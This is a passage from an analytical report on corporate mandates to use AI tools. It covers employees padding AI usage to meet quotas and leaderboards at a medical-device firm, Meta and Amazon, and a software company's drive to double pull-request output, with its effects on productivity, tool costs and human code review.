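|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.69 | −42.93 to −16.91 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −25.97 | −33.07 to −18.99 |
| Other, work-related queries | −2.72 | −14.23 to +7.48 |
| Sales, for sales staff only | About +7% | About +1% to +15% |

Total use fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. The average drop per employee is much smaller than the 100 queries in the worked example because it includes employees who sent few or no queries. Among employees who had come close to 200 queries in at least one month, the average drop was about 59.

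The small change in work-related queries fits the model's prediction that useful work stays the same, but the interval is wide enough to include a loss of 14 queries a month. When the researchers let each branch follow its own trend over time, the estimated loss grew from 2.72 to 8.68.

The comparison also assumes that the branches that switched were otherwise like those that didn't. The branches that switched had used the assistant more beforehand, averaging 88 queries a month against 67, though with so few branches that gap could easily be chance. A branch that acts quickly on a memo may also be better run. But use in the two groups had followed similar trends before the switch, so better management would explain the results only if it began to matter in the same month the target changed.

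The number of queries about a specific product and a specific customer, problem or set of data rose by 11.5 per employee per month, a result that the model does not cover. Employees also asked the assistant slightly more often to produce something, such as a draft or a calculation, and their instructions became clearer. They may have taken more care over each query once they no longer had to make 200.

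### Why the rise in sales is uncertain

The study has individual sales figures for more than 500 sales employees in only eight branches. Each branch applied the new target to everyone at once, so the study is closer to a comparison of eight branches than of 500 people. A big hospital order or a new local manager could affect a whole branch.

When Gong and colleagues left out one branch at a time, the estimate changed little. They also used a statistical method suited to small numbers of groups, which gave about a 3% probability of a result this large if the target had no effect. These checks make it less likely that a single branch or chance produced the rise.

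The size of the estimated sales increase is harder to believe. Sales staff each sent about 30 fewer queries a month under the lower target. If a query took two minutes, that saved each person an hour, less than 1% of a working month. The study also found that an employee's sales were about 0.025% lower for each additional repeated or off-task query in a month. At that rate, cutting 28 such queries would raise sales by about 0.7%, a tenth of the estimated increase.

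Something else would have to explain most of the 7%. Employees may have used the assistant better, or the rush to fill the quota may have come just when they needed to close the month's deals. The researchers say they can't separate these explanations with their data. The result is good evidence that the lower target didn't hurt sales, but another company shouldn't expect to sell 7% more by halving a quota.

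### Padding that looks like work

The 31% figure probably misses a lot of padding. If an employee reworded the same question five times, none of the queries would count as an exact repeat. The classifier also treated a single term from the employee's field as clearly work-related, so a salesperson could type the name of a product, ignore the answer and get credit for a useful query.

Based on a rough check using the model, some queries about work were probably sent only to meet the target. An employee who sent 200 queries with the average mix would have sent 62 low-quality ones and 138 that looked useful. If she needed all 138, she would likely have kept sending them when the target fell to 100. But under the lower target, three-quarters of active users sent no more than 110 queries in total.

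Employees who had been near the old threshold cut 39 repeated or off-task queries a month, but also about 20 work-related ones. Across all employees, the most specific queries increased while total work-related queries barely changed, so less specific work-related queries must have fallen by roughly 14 a month.

Alternatively, the higher target may have sustained some useful activity. An employee who had to reach 200 might have looked up a regulation she would otherwise have guessed at. The query logs can't settle this because they don't show whether anyone used the answers.

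The measure can also overcount padding, since a person may repeat a question because the first answer was poor, or ask about dinner out of curiosity. Even under the lower target, 18% of queries were repeated or off-task. But repeats clustered near the deadline and fell when the target did, although the assistant hadn't changed, so ordinary retries can't explain most of them.

Padding extended beyond people who disliked the tool. Employees who had tried it before the order cut their use by about 53 queries when the target fell, more than twice as much as those who hadn't, partly because they had used it more to begin with. Managers cut theirs by 44, compared with 26 for other staff, even though some managers presumably had to enforce the quota.

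### How engineers use up tokens

An engineer can inflate her usage with much less effort than a salesperson who has to think of another question. She can give a coding agent one instruction and leave it running while she does something else. Token use is also a poor measure of work, since JetBrains engineers who used twice as many tokens made only slightly more commits.

A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about three ways they deliberately used extra tokens. They asked an AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as looking up the answers. They had it build a prototype of a feature they never intended to work on, asked for a few changes and threw it all away. They also used the agent by default on work that would have been much faster by hand, and then watched it fail.

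In the quota model, workers pad their usage without doing less useful work. But the engineer's first and third methods replace a quick way of working with a slow one, which leaves less time for everything else. This is closer to what Holmström and Milgrom described.

According to an engineer at Salesforce, developers there asked their agents to build products that were unrelated to their jobs and that they would never release. Many also looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone aimed for 5% more than last month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year without anyone raising the official minimum.

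Much of this padding, such as throwaway prototypes, never reaches a code reviewer. But when an engineer uses an agent for a change she could have made better by hand, a colleague may have to review the result. One developer at Meta told Gergely that some outages there seemed to come from careless AI-generated code, and that the person behind one of them seemed to care more about producing a lot of it than about the quality of the product. Padding can also make managers overestimate how much work AI is doing, which matters if they use that estimate to decide how many engineers they need.

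### Claudeonomics at Meta

A leaderboard always gives people near the top a reason to use more AI, unlike a quota, which gives them no reason to continue once they reach it. In early 2026, a Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude, on the company's internal network. It used company data on the token use of more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard".

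Meta hadn't ordered the leaderboard, but it resembled the company's own practice. According to the Chinese journalist 龙, Meta tried in 2025 to turn AI adoption into a game by tracking employees' use and encouraging them to increase it.

The dashboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. Munis reports that the top user averaged 281 billion. If that was over the same 30 days, it was about 400 times the per-employee average and more than 100,000 tokens a second. No one could read output that fast, although most of those tokens were probably old text that agents processed repeatedly.

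Gergely estimated the total cost at $900 million at Anthropic's public prices and guessed that Meta might have paid more than $100 million after discounts. At the $5 per million tokens that Munis used for the top user, the total would be about $300 million. These are all estimates rather than what Meta actually paid, and they don't separate useful work from waste.

Munis reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their counts. The engineers who spoke to Gergely described many colleagues running an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens with little or no result. They said people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, and that anyone could see this in their prompt logs. One longtime engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra activity as training data for its next coding model, but admitted that nobody had said so.

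The leaderboard disappeared within two days of The Information's April 2026 report on it. According to a notice posted in its place, it had been "a fun way for people to look at tokens" and was closed because someone had shared its data outside the company. Gergely writes that Meta abolished it after criticism on social media. Meta told Munis that the employee chose to take it down without being asked by the company. The employee may still have felt pressure to remove it, because the project had just embarrassed the company.

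Meta kept a separate, official dashboard of engineers' token use. Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had praised an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was, he said, five to ten times more productive. "Keep doing it," Bosworth said. "No limit." But in an internal memo that April, according to 龙, he warned that nobody should use AI tools for their own sake and that token use did not measure impact. These positions are compatible because Bosworth was praising what the engineer produced, but an employee who produced little could still copy the spending.

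### Kirorank at Amazon

Amazon's leaderboard, Kirorank, scored employees on their activity in Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. It came with badges for employees' profiles in the staff directory. Amazon says employees created it as a trial project and that it was never a formal or approved tool.

404 Media spoke to several employees who admitted cheating to move up the rankings. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) retells the account of one who began after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. The employee said it was possible to automate prompts and generate large amounts of activity unrelated to the job. They also enjoyed finding ways to increase that activity, which they called "the most fun I've had at work".

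MeshClaw is an Amazon tool for creating agents that connect to workplace software. Slashdot's *Amazon Employees Are 'Tokenmaxxing' Due To Pressure To Use AI Tools* (2026) quotes a Financial Times report in which employees said colleagues were using MeshClaw to automate unnecessary tasks and raise their token counts. This may not have raised anyone's score on Kirorank, which measured activity in a different tool.

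Amazon shut Kirorank down on 29 May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The internal announcement said Kirorank had achieved its goal of making people aware of what AI could do, but some employees suspected that management wanted to stop the waste. HR Brew reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," which gives that suspicion some support. Both reasons could be true, since once nearly everyone has tried AI, a company has less need to encourage its use and more reason to worry about the bill.

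Amazon told Fortune that only some employees had used Kirorank, but employees told 404 Media that it was widely accessible at the company. Amazon also said that it doesn't require teams to use AI or measure performance by usage, and that it monitors tokens to understand costs. The employee's account of the performance review conflicts with the spirit of that statement, though one manager may have acted against company policy.

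### How common gaming is

Employees at Meta and Amazon independently described people inflating their AI use, and some at Amazon admitted doing it themselves. These accounts are good evidence that it happened, but they are not enough to estimate how many people did it. Reporters spoke to a small number of employees, and those with a striking story were more likely to talk and to appear in an article. Several were also describing their colleagues, whose reasons they may have misunderstood.

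Leaderboards are weak evidence of how common wasteful use is. The 250 people on the Claudeonomics leaderboard were about 0.3% of Meta's workforce, and they were listed because their use was extreme. Even if all of them were wasting tokens, the other 99.7% might have been using AI sensibly, or padding their use by small daily amounts that would not appear on a leaderboard.

The Adaptavist survey, in which about half of developers admitted using AI more than necessary, also covers ordinary users. But it doesn't show how much of their use was unnecessary, since a developer who asks one pointless question a week could give the same answer as one who runs agents all night. To estimate how much use is padding, a company would need to examine a random sample of its own logs, as Gong and colleagues did with queries. It would also need to know what each engineer was working on, because an agent's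 failed attempt to fix a difficult bug can look much like a task invented to use up tokens.

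## What happened at a software company told to double its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. This was a target for output, whereas the quota at the medical-device company covered only use of the tool.

He and colleagues studied what followed. The company, which they do not name, sells an online customer-support platform to other businesses. It has several hundred engineers and pays for AI coding tools without limiting licences or tokens. It gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis.

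Those records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Usage logs from two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, show who used AI each month and how many lines it wrote for them. Most estimates use the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the logs, 451 of them used one of the tools at some point and 113 never did.

### How the researchers compared developers

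Simply comparing developers who use AI with those who don't would be misleading, because early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had AI. Comparing the whole company before and after the order wouldn't work either, since Claude Code arrived that same summer.

But developers started using AI in different months, some with Cursor before the email and others with Claude Code after it. The researchers used these staggered starts in a design called staggered difference-in-differences. As in the comparison between branches of the medical-device company, colleagues whose AI use stayed the same show how much a developer's output would have changed anyway.

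The comparison here uses percentages. If a developer's output rises by 35% after she starts using AI, while her colleagues' output rises by 10% over the same months, the estimated effect of AI is about 23% (1.35 / 1.10 ≈ 1.23).

The researchers make this comparison for everyone at once with an equation:

log(*y*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *β*₁ Adoptedᵢₜ + *β*₂ Postₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer *i* opened in month *t*, and *α*ᵢ is that developer's usual level. Adoptedᵢₜ equals 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise. Postₜ equals 1 in the months after the order, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the variation the equation doesn't explain. Because the equation uses logarithms, each coefficient can be converted to a multiplier. If *β*₁ is 0.2, starting to use AI multiplies output by *e*^0.2, or about 1.22.

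The researchers' preferred version replaces the single Post term with a separate term for each calendar month. These terms absorb anything that affects everyone in a given month, such as a holiday, a new model or pressure from management. If the order led all developers to split their work into 10% more pull requests in September, the estimate for someone who started using AI that month would include only her increase beyond that 10%.

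The result is the effect of AI only if AI users would otherwise have followed the same path as the comparison group, an assumption known as parallel trends. Nobody can observe that path, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. At this company they did, with no significant difference in the months before developers started using AI. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, warn that such checks often miss real differences. The checks also can't detect a change that begins in the same month as AI use, as when a developer decides to work harder and installs Claude Code in the same week.

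### Why the output figures differ

The company reached its goal. In the first four months of 2025, active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, ten months after the order, they opened an average of 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Staff changes don't explain the rise, since the 246 developers who were active in both periods increased their output 2.15-fold. The official measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold.

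The estimates of what produced this increase are smaller.

| What the estimate measures | Change in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Shift after the order's date, apart from each developer's own AI use | About +10% |
| Start of AI use, before any gain from further use | About +12% |
| AI use at its April 2026 level, with a term for each month | 1.46 times |
| AI use at its April 2026 level, with one before-and-after term | 1.81 times |
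| Whole company, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 times |

The 12% is the immediate change when a developer starts using AI. The researchers reach 1.46 by adding a term for the number of lines AI had written for that developer in earlier months. They treat 1.46 as their main estimate because the monthly terms remove changes that affected everyone.

The company-wide figure includes those changes. Output rose by roughly 43% on top of the estimated effect of each developer's own AI use (2.09 / 1.46 ≈ 1.43), and much of that shared rise came in early 2026. AI may also explain some of this rise, for example if better models helped everyone at once or developers used AI tools that the logs didn't cover. Or people may have worked harder as the June deadline approached. He and colleagues therefore put AI's total effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times, and they can't narrow the range with their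 data.

The researchers also write that the gain kept growing as developers used AI more, but most of that growth came early. In the preferred model, a developer's first 1,000 AI-written lines are associated with about 19% more pull requests, while going from 50,000 lines to 100,000 adds less than 2%. That pattern is partly a result of their choice to use a logarithm, and with other choices, the estimated total gain ranges from 1.40 to 1.59 times. But a separate month-by-month estimate also showed little steady growth. The average gain was 1.32 times three months after developers started, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine.

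How much a developer used AI mattered more than how long ago they started. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use could be a result of high output as well as a cause of it, because a developer who ships a lot of work with AI also accumulates a lot of AI-written lines. The tripling is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a light user had to meet a usage quota.

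### Why the method changes the answer

The size of the gain also depends on which people the researchers compare. The estimates in the next table represent the effect of AI as a single average step, with no separate term for accumulated use, so they are not directly comparable with the 1.46.

| Method | Estimated effect of using AI |
|---|---|
| One before-and-after term | +42% |
| One before-and-after term, without the 113 developers who never used the tools | +45% |
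| A term for each month | +22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna method | +18%, not statistically significant |
| Borusyak method | +14%, borderline significant |

The drop from 42% to 22% comes mainly from the shared rise in early 2026. A single before-and-after term can't account for that rise, so the equation's estimate of AI's effect includes part of it.

The last two methods never compare a new AI user with someone who already uses AI. Roth and colleagues call such comparisons "forbidden" because AI may still be changing the existing user's output, which makes that person a poor proxy for a developer without it. But avoiding these comparisons left few people to compare with by early 2026, because almost everyone at the company had started using AI. The output of the few who hadn't was rising too.

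Of the 113 developers classed as non-users based on the logs, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI work. When the researchers reclassified them and moved some other developers' start dates earlier, the 42% estimate rose to about 51%. This supports their view that the smaller estimates are too low. Still, the two methods that economists designed for this kind of data give the weakest results, so the study is better evidence that AI raised output than of how much it did.

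*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a figure similar to the 1.46. The study compared 16,223 Microsoft engineers with themselves from week to week in 2025. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks without it, when they spent similar amounts of time in their code editors and web browsers. Use of Copilot in programs such as Word and Excel had almost no link with pull requests. This makes it less likely that engineers were just keener on AI in their busy weeks, but they may still have used Copilot most when they had work that suited it.

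### Who gained and what the tools cost

At the company told to double its output, junior and senior engineers had similar gains, between 27% and 42% by the simplest method. Managers gained 86%, probably because many had been writing little code and AI let them contribute more. The gains varied more with the age of the code. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so their age may not be the reason for the difference.

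The researchers found no sign that AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, three Anthropic models. They had little chance of finding one because only 36 developers had a month without recorded AI use after Opus 4.6 came out. If a new model also helped people whose AI use went unrecorded, the comparison would miss that benefit.

Tool spending rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code went from $42 to $856 per developer per month, about 20 times as much, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request rose from roughly $1.60 to $19. If the extra spending produced all of the extra pull requests, each additional pull request cost about $45.

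The tenfold rise may be exaggerated, because some developers were still using Cursor in July and the company has no dollar figures for that use. The $45 is small compared with an engineer's pay, but it leaves out the time engineers spent directing the agents and the time their colleagues spent on review.

### Four checks for gaming

Developers who know that managers count pull requests can produce more of them without doing more work, as Goodhart's law predicts. He et al. checked for this in four ways.

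They first checked the timing. If developers were reacting to pressure, output should have jumped soon after the email, among AI users and non-users alike. It rose by only about 10% then, and the larger gains came when individual developers started using AI. This is good evidence against developers across the company padding their counts right away. It doesn't rule out padding that began later, such as in the spring as the deadline approached, or when developers got a tool that made it easy.

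The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Splitting one change into several pull requests would be the easiest way to inflate the count, but it would make them smaller, so splitting alone can't explain this pattern. But AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same feature, so longer pull requests don't necessarily contain more useful work. Once the researchers added the monthly terms, the increase in lines per developer when people started using AI was only about 6% and could have been due to chance.

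The extra work was not mostly routine chores, such as updating the outside software that code relies on, which agents do easily and developers could also have used to pad their counts. The researchers sorted pull requests by title and branch name. They estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer's bug fixes rose 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold, compared with 1.9-fold for maintenance.

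Relying on titles weakens this check because AI tools write more regular titles than people do, and a third of all pull requests fit no category. The researchers also lacked the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. An engineer who merges a faulty feature and then fixes it adds two pull requests to her count.

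Longer hours explain part of the gain. Developers went from 14.1 to 15.2 active days a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The researchers attribute at most a fifth of the increase to extra days, but counting days misses extra hours worked within a day. The time between a developer's first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes, though more pull requests would lengthen that span even if she worked the same hours.

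Together the checks make it unlikely that crude gaming produced most of the increase, but they don't show how much the added code achieved. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used task-tracking records, which this study lacked, from 718 companies. They estimate that pull requests rose by 23% when companies adopted coding agents, but the number of completed tasks didn't rise significantly. Their data rule out an increase in completed tasks of more than 12%. They found no sign that tasks had become longer, which would have hidden a gain. An increase in pull requests can therefore overstate what a company delivers even if nobody is cheating.

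### What happened to code review

By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, partly because it had more developers. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The researchers measured human review coverage, the percentage of pull requests that a person other than the author reviews. They also separated substantive reviews, in which a person writes at least one comment, from silent approvals, in which a person approves without commenting.

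| Share of pull requests with | At the start | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A substantive human review | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only a silent approval | About 50% | About 50% |

The total grew so much that people did more review work even as the share of pull requests with a substantive review fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the starting percentages apply to early 2025, the number with a substantive review rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

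The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. These figures don't prove that she had stopped paying attention, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have no comments, particularly if the change is small. But pull requests had become larger, which should have given her more to comment on.

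Reviewers checked AI work at least as closely as other work. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI work were as likely as others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The labelled pull requests may have involved harder tasks, which would explain some of the delay.

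The company eventually got faster by sending fewer changes to human reviewers. Late in the study, it began letting software approve some pull requests after an AI review. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took at least 66 hours, but that threshold later fell. For pull requests with a substantive human review, the threshold was 63 hours before the volume rose, peaked at about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

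The study has no comparison company, and review may have been changing elsewhere too. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after AI agents arrived, but that the same happened in repositories without agents. Some of the decline in review at the company might therefore have occurred without the order, or even without its developers' own use of AI. The approvals made by software are much less likely to have happened anyway, since the company chose to allow them.

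### Why stable revert rates are weak reassurance

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of work that developers had to undo or repair. An increase would be expected if weaker review had let many more faults through. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The number of reverts per developer rose an estimated 1.4-fold, but more slowly than pull requests as a whole.

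The researchers also looked at what developers did in the week or two after merging a change. After merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than doing an unusual amount of repair work.

These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they would miss many slower or less visible problems. Developers can't revert a faulty change until someone notices the fault, which may take longer when fewer people read the code. The check on follow-up fixes covers only those by the original author, so it misses repairs by colleagues, and it doesn't show whether a fix touched the same files. The researchers also had no records of service failures. Developers may have given AI the safer changes.

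Code can also get worse without failing. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to compare 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 that didn't. The Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. Many of these projects had only a few contributors, and they used tools from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not carry over to a company with newer agents. But a revert rate wouldn't reveal this kind of damage, which slows later work.

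The company's records don't show how good its automated reviewers were, so it is unclear how much it lost by replacing human ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on pull requests that had introduced known bugs. The reviewer using Opus 4.6, the newest of the three Anthropic models released during the company study, caught 47.7% of the bugs in open-source code. By July 2026 the best model, Opus 5, caught 71.9%. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on one large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

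Automated review of 84% of pull requests therefore catches far fewer than 84% of the bugs. But human reviewers miss bugs too. In the same test, the best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of the bugs that the original review had missed and people had found only after merging. The test can't measure how well AI catches bugs that no person ever found. It does suggest that adding AI review to human review would catch more bugs than either alone, but this company partly replaced human review with AI review.

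### Recommendations and limits

He and colleagues advise companies to treat an AI mandate as the start of a long reorganisation. They recommend planning over several quarters, helping people use the tools effectively before requiring them to meet the target, and tracking other measures alongside the output count. For code review, they recommend setting targets for both coverage and depth, deciding in advance which pull requests can go ahead without human review, and keeping track of code that people no longer read.

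The advice on review is better supported, because this company defined success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not capture the shift away from human review. The advice to build up use before demanding results is sensible, but it relies partly on the link between heavy use and high output, and either could cause the other.

The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this because it was enthusiastic about AI, had many new repositories and put no limit on tool budgets. The researchers regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Chen and Stratton's finding of a 23% rise in pull requests across many companies is consistent with that view, though their estimate would be lower anyway because it includes people at agent-adopting companies who never used agents.

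Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and the most eager may have changed other habits at the same time. The company also gave everybody the same target on the same day. It could have measured the effect of the tools or the target better by giving either one to some teams a few months before others.

For that reason the study can't isolate the effect of the order itself. The 10% shift at the date of the order may include the effects of other changes that summer, and it leaves out any effect the order had by getting people to start using AI. Most developers started using Claude Code after the email, but that was also when they got access to it. If the order persuaded many who would otherwise have waited, it caused some of the gain from AI use, but it may have added very little if they would have started that summer anyway. The order's effect on review is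 also uncertain, because the company might have introduced automated reviewers without a target to double output.

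## Whether orders or useful tools reduce human code review

At the company told to double its output, the share of pull requests that a second person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The order may have caused that fall, but useful tools might have given reviewers more code than they could handle even without it. Both explanations depend on how much time people have for review.

### How volume uses up review time

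The average time available for each pull request is the reviewers' total time divided by the number of pull requests:

minutes per pull request = 60 × *R* × *h* / *P*

Here *R* is the number of reviewers, *h* is the hours each spends on review in a week, and *P* is the number of pull requests that week.

Suppose a team opens 100 pull requests and has ten reviewers who each spend five hours on review. That gives them 50 hours, or 30 minutes per pull request. If the team grows to 15 reviewers and opens 300 pull requests with AI, the reviewers have 75 hours, or 15 minutes per pull request. If they still spend 30 minutes on each, they can review 150, and the other 150 get no human review.

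These proportions are close to those at the company told to double its output, where the typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. A reviewer would have to read about three and a half times as fast to get through the larger pull request in half the time.

The team could keep spending 30 minutes on each review by adding 15 reviewers, or by having the current 15 review for ten hours a week. Otherwise it has to shorten its reviews, give some of them to software or merge fewer changes. An AI reviewer reduces people's work only if they read less or read faster. If they still read the whole change, and the AI's comments as well, it adds to their work.

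Review time varies widely around the average, since a sensible team spends an hour on code that moves money and a few seconds on a spelling correction. A team whose extra pull requests are mostly trivial may cope well. But the calculation is the same whether engineers tripled their output because their boss demanded it or because they like their agents.

### What reviewers say about the load

Reviewers described this shortage of time in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026). Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of people there who had recently commented on code, and used 2,590 responses. They don't name the company, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and Newman did the research as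 an intern there. Developers at the company had wide access to AI tools and encouragement to experiment.

The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Of the respondents, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume than before, and 22% found it easier. The next table shows how often respondents encountered four problems compared with before AI-assisted coding.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
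|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than she wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| A pull request merged before she could review it | 19% | 14% |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. The survey is therefore better evidence that reviews have become shallower than that they are being skipped, although reviewers may not know about changes that nobody showed them. Only about 240 to 320 people answered each of these four questions, and the survey's response rate was 9%. Overloaded reviewers may have been more eager to answer, or too busy to do so.

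Most respondents (82%) had already used AI to review code. 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse. Most also said it made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI, and they might have been further behind without it.

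More than half of reviewers said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time about whether their own review was adequate after relying on AI. But 71% said their attention had moved toward design and intent. Shortening human review may do less harm if software has already dealt with the small faults.

To cope with a shortage of time, about a third of the developers had given more time to review, and 18% had blocked oversized pull requests or seen colleagues do so. When Newman and colleagues asked which two changes to how their teams and organisations work had helped most, respondents most often chose expecting authors to check their own code before submitting it. This moves some of the work back to the person who generated the code. Several interviewees had met authors who couldn't explain their own changes because an agent had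 made them.

### How an order could reduce review

An order to use AI could bring this overload on sooner. The medical-device company's quota quickly got many more employees to try its assistant. At the company told to double its output, most developers began using AI after the email, but He and colleagues couldn't separate the order's effect from other changes that summer, so the claim that the order brought the review problem forward is an inference. If engineers would have adopted the tools a year later anyway, reviewers would eventually have faced much the same load.

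A company can also reward volume and give no credit for review. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that numbers such as merging three pull requests a week may count for more in performance reviews. Another complained that leaders think about how fast AI can write code and forget the time it takes to review it. Under Holmström and Milgrom's theory, an engineer in this position would move time from reviewing to writing. But at the company that doubled its output, where the target counted merged pull requests, reviewers neither cut back on commented reviews nor did more of them as the volume grew. The target may have encouraged this, but it could also have happened without it.

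Holding down staff numbers could also reduce review. If teams must show that AI can't do the work before they hire, as at Shopify, *P* could grow while *R* stays fixed. In the example, ten reviewers would have only ten minutes for each of the 300 pull requests. This is only arithmetic, because no study has measured review under such a rule. Limited hiring also can't explain the fall at the company told to double its output, because the number of reviewers there grew by half.

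Management affects review most directly when it lets software approve changes, as the company in He and colleagues' study eventually did for some code changes. The software company StrongDM has gone further and, according to Newman and colleagues, gives its agents the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In contrast, the guidelines of Debian, a large open-source project, require human review of every pull request.

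A company could impose a review rule like StrongDM's without telling anyone to use AI. Nobody has shown that companies with usage quotas or output targets are more likely to adopt such a rule, but the timing at the company told to double its output hints at a link. The company introduced AI reviewers for everybody at about the time of the order, and from then on 82% of pull requests got an automated review, whether or not the author used AI that month. Much of the growth in volume came later, in early 2026, so management evidently didn't wait for reviewers to be overwhelmed before bringing in AI reviewers. This is consistent with pressure from management, but an enthusiastic company might have done the same without a target, and adding an AI reviewer doesn't by itself remove a human one.

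### Rising volume without an order

The rival explanation is that AI helps engineers produce more, and that review falls behind whether or not anyone ordered them to use it. The Microsoft study by Heilman and colleagues is the best evidence for the first part. They used 43 weeks of data and sorted each engineer's weeks into four levels of Copilot use, from none to at least 165 interactions, such as prompts and accepted suggestions. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in low-use weeks than in their own weeks without Copilot, 39% more in moderate-use weeks and about 41% more in the highest-use weeks.

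Microsoft engineers face some pressure to use AI, as the company's dashboards show. But the study compares each engineer's weeks of light and heavy AI use, and adjusts for anything that affected all the engineers in a given week. A standing order from the top would apply in both kinds of week, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

A team deadline could explain the link if it made an engineer both use Copilot and finish more work. The researchers therefore checked her teammates' output in the same weeks, and it differed by only about 1 to 2%. They didn't assign Copilot use at random, so they couldn't rule out that engineers use it most when their tasks are easier or they feel more motivated.

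If everyone on a team opened 40% more pull requests and nothing else changed, the 30 minutes in the example would fall to about 21. The extra pull requests may also take longer to read, because those that touched seven or more files increased the most, by 70%.

However, these engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot heavily, so higher output doesn't have to mean fewer reviews. The researchers checked this to see whether engineers were writing more only by reviewing less. The number of reviews doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code, and the Copilot programs in the study were mostly editor assistants from before agents became common at Microsoft.

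### Review in open-source projects

Open-source projects are a useful comparison because they have no chief executive who can order contributors to use AI, although many contributors have employers who can. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers two projects that make software for running language models. One of them, vLLM, went from an average of 38 merged pull requests a month in its first period to 797 in the most recent one. The study didn't measure how many of these pull requests AI wrote, and a growing number of contributors may explain much of the rise.

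Data on review itself come from public projects where researchers could identify agents' work. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) compares human and agent pull requests from contributors who lack special privileges in a project and so can't approve their own changes. Someone other than the author reviewed 82.7% of the pull requests that people wrote and 63.6% of those that agents wrote. The gap remained after adjustments for the size of the change, the popularity of the project, and other factors.

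Agents' changes also merge faster. In *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 391 Java projects, the median time to merge was 0.6 hours for pull requests made with agents and 9.7 hours for the rest, even though the agents' changes were larger. Half of these projects had three or fewer people opening pull requests, so in many cases there may have been hardly anyone to ask for a review.

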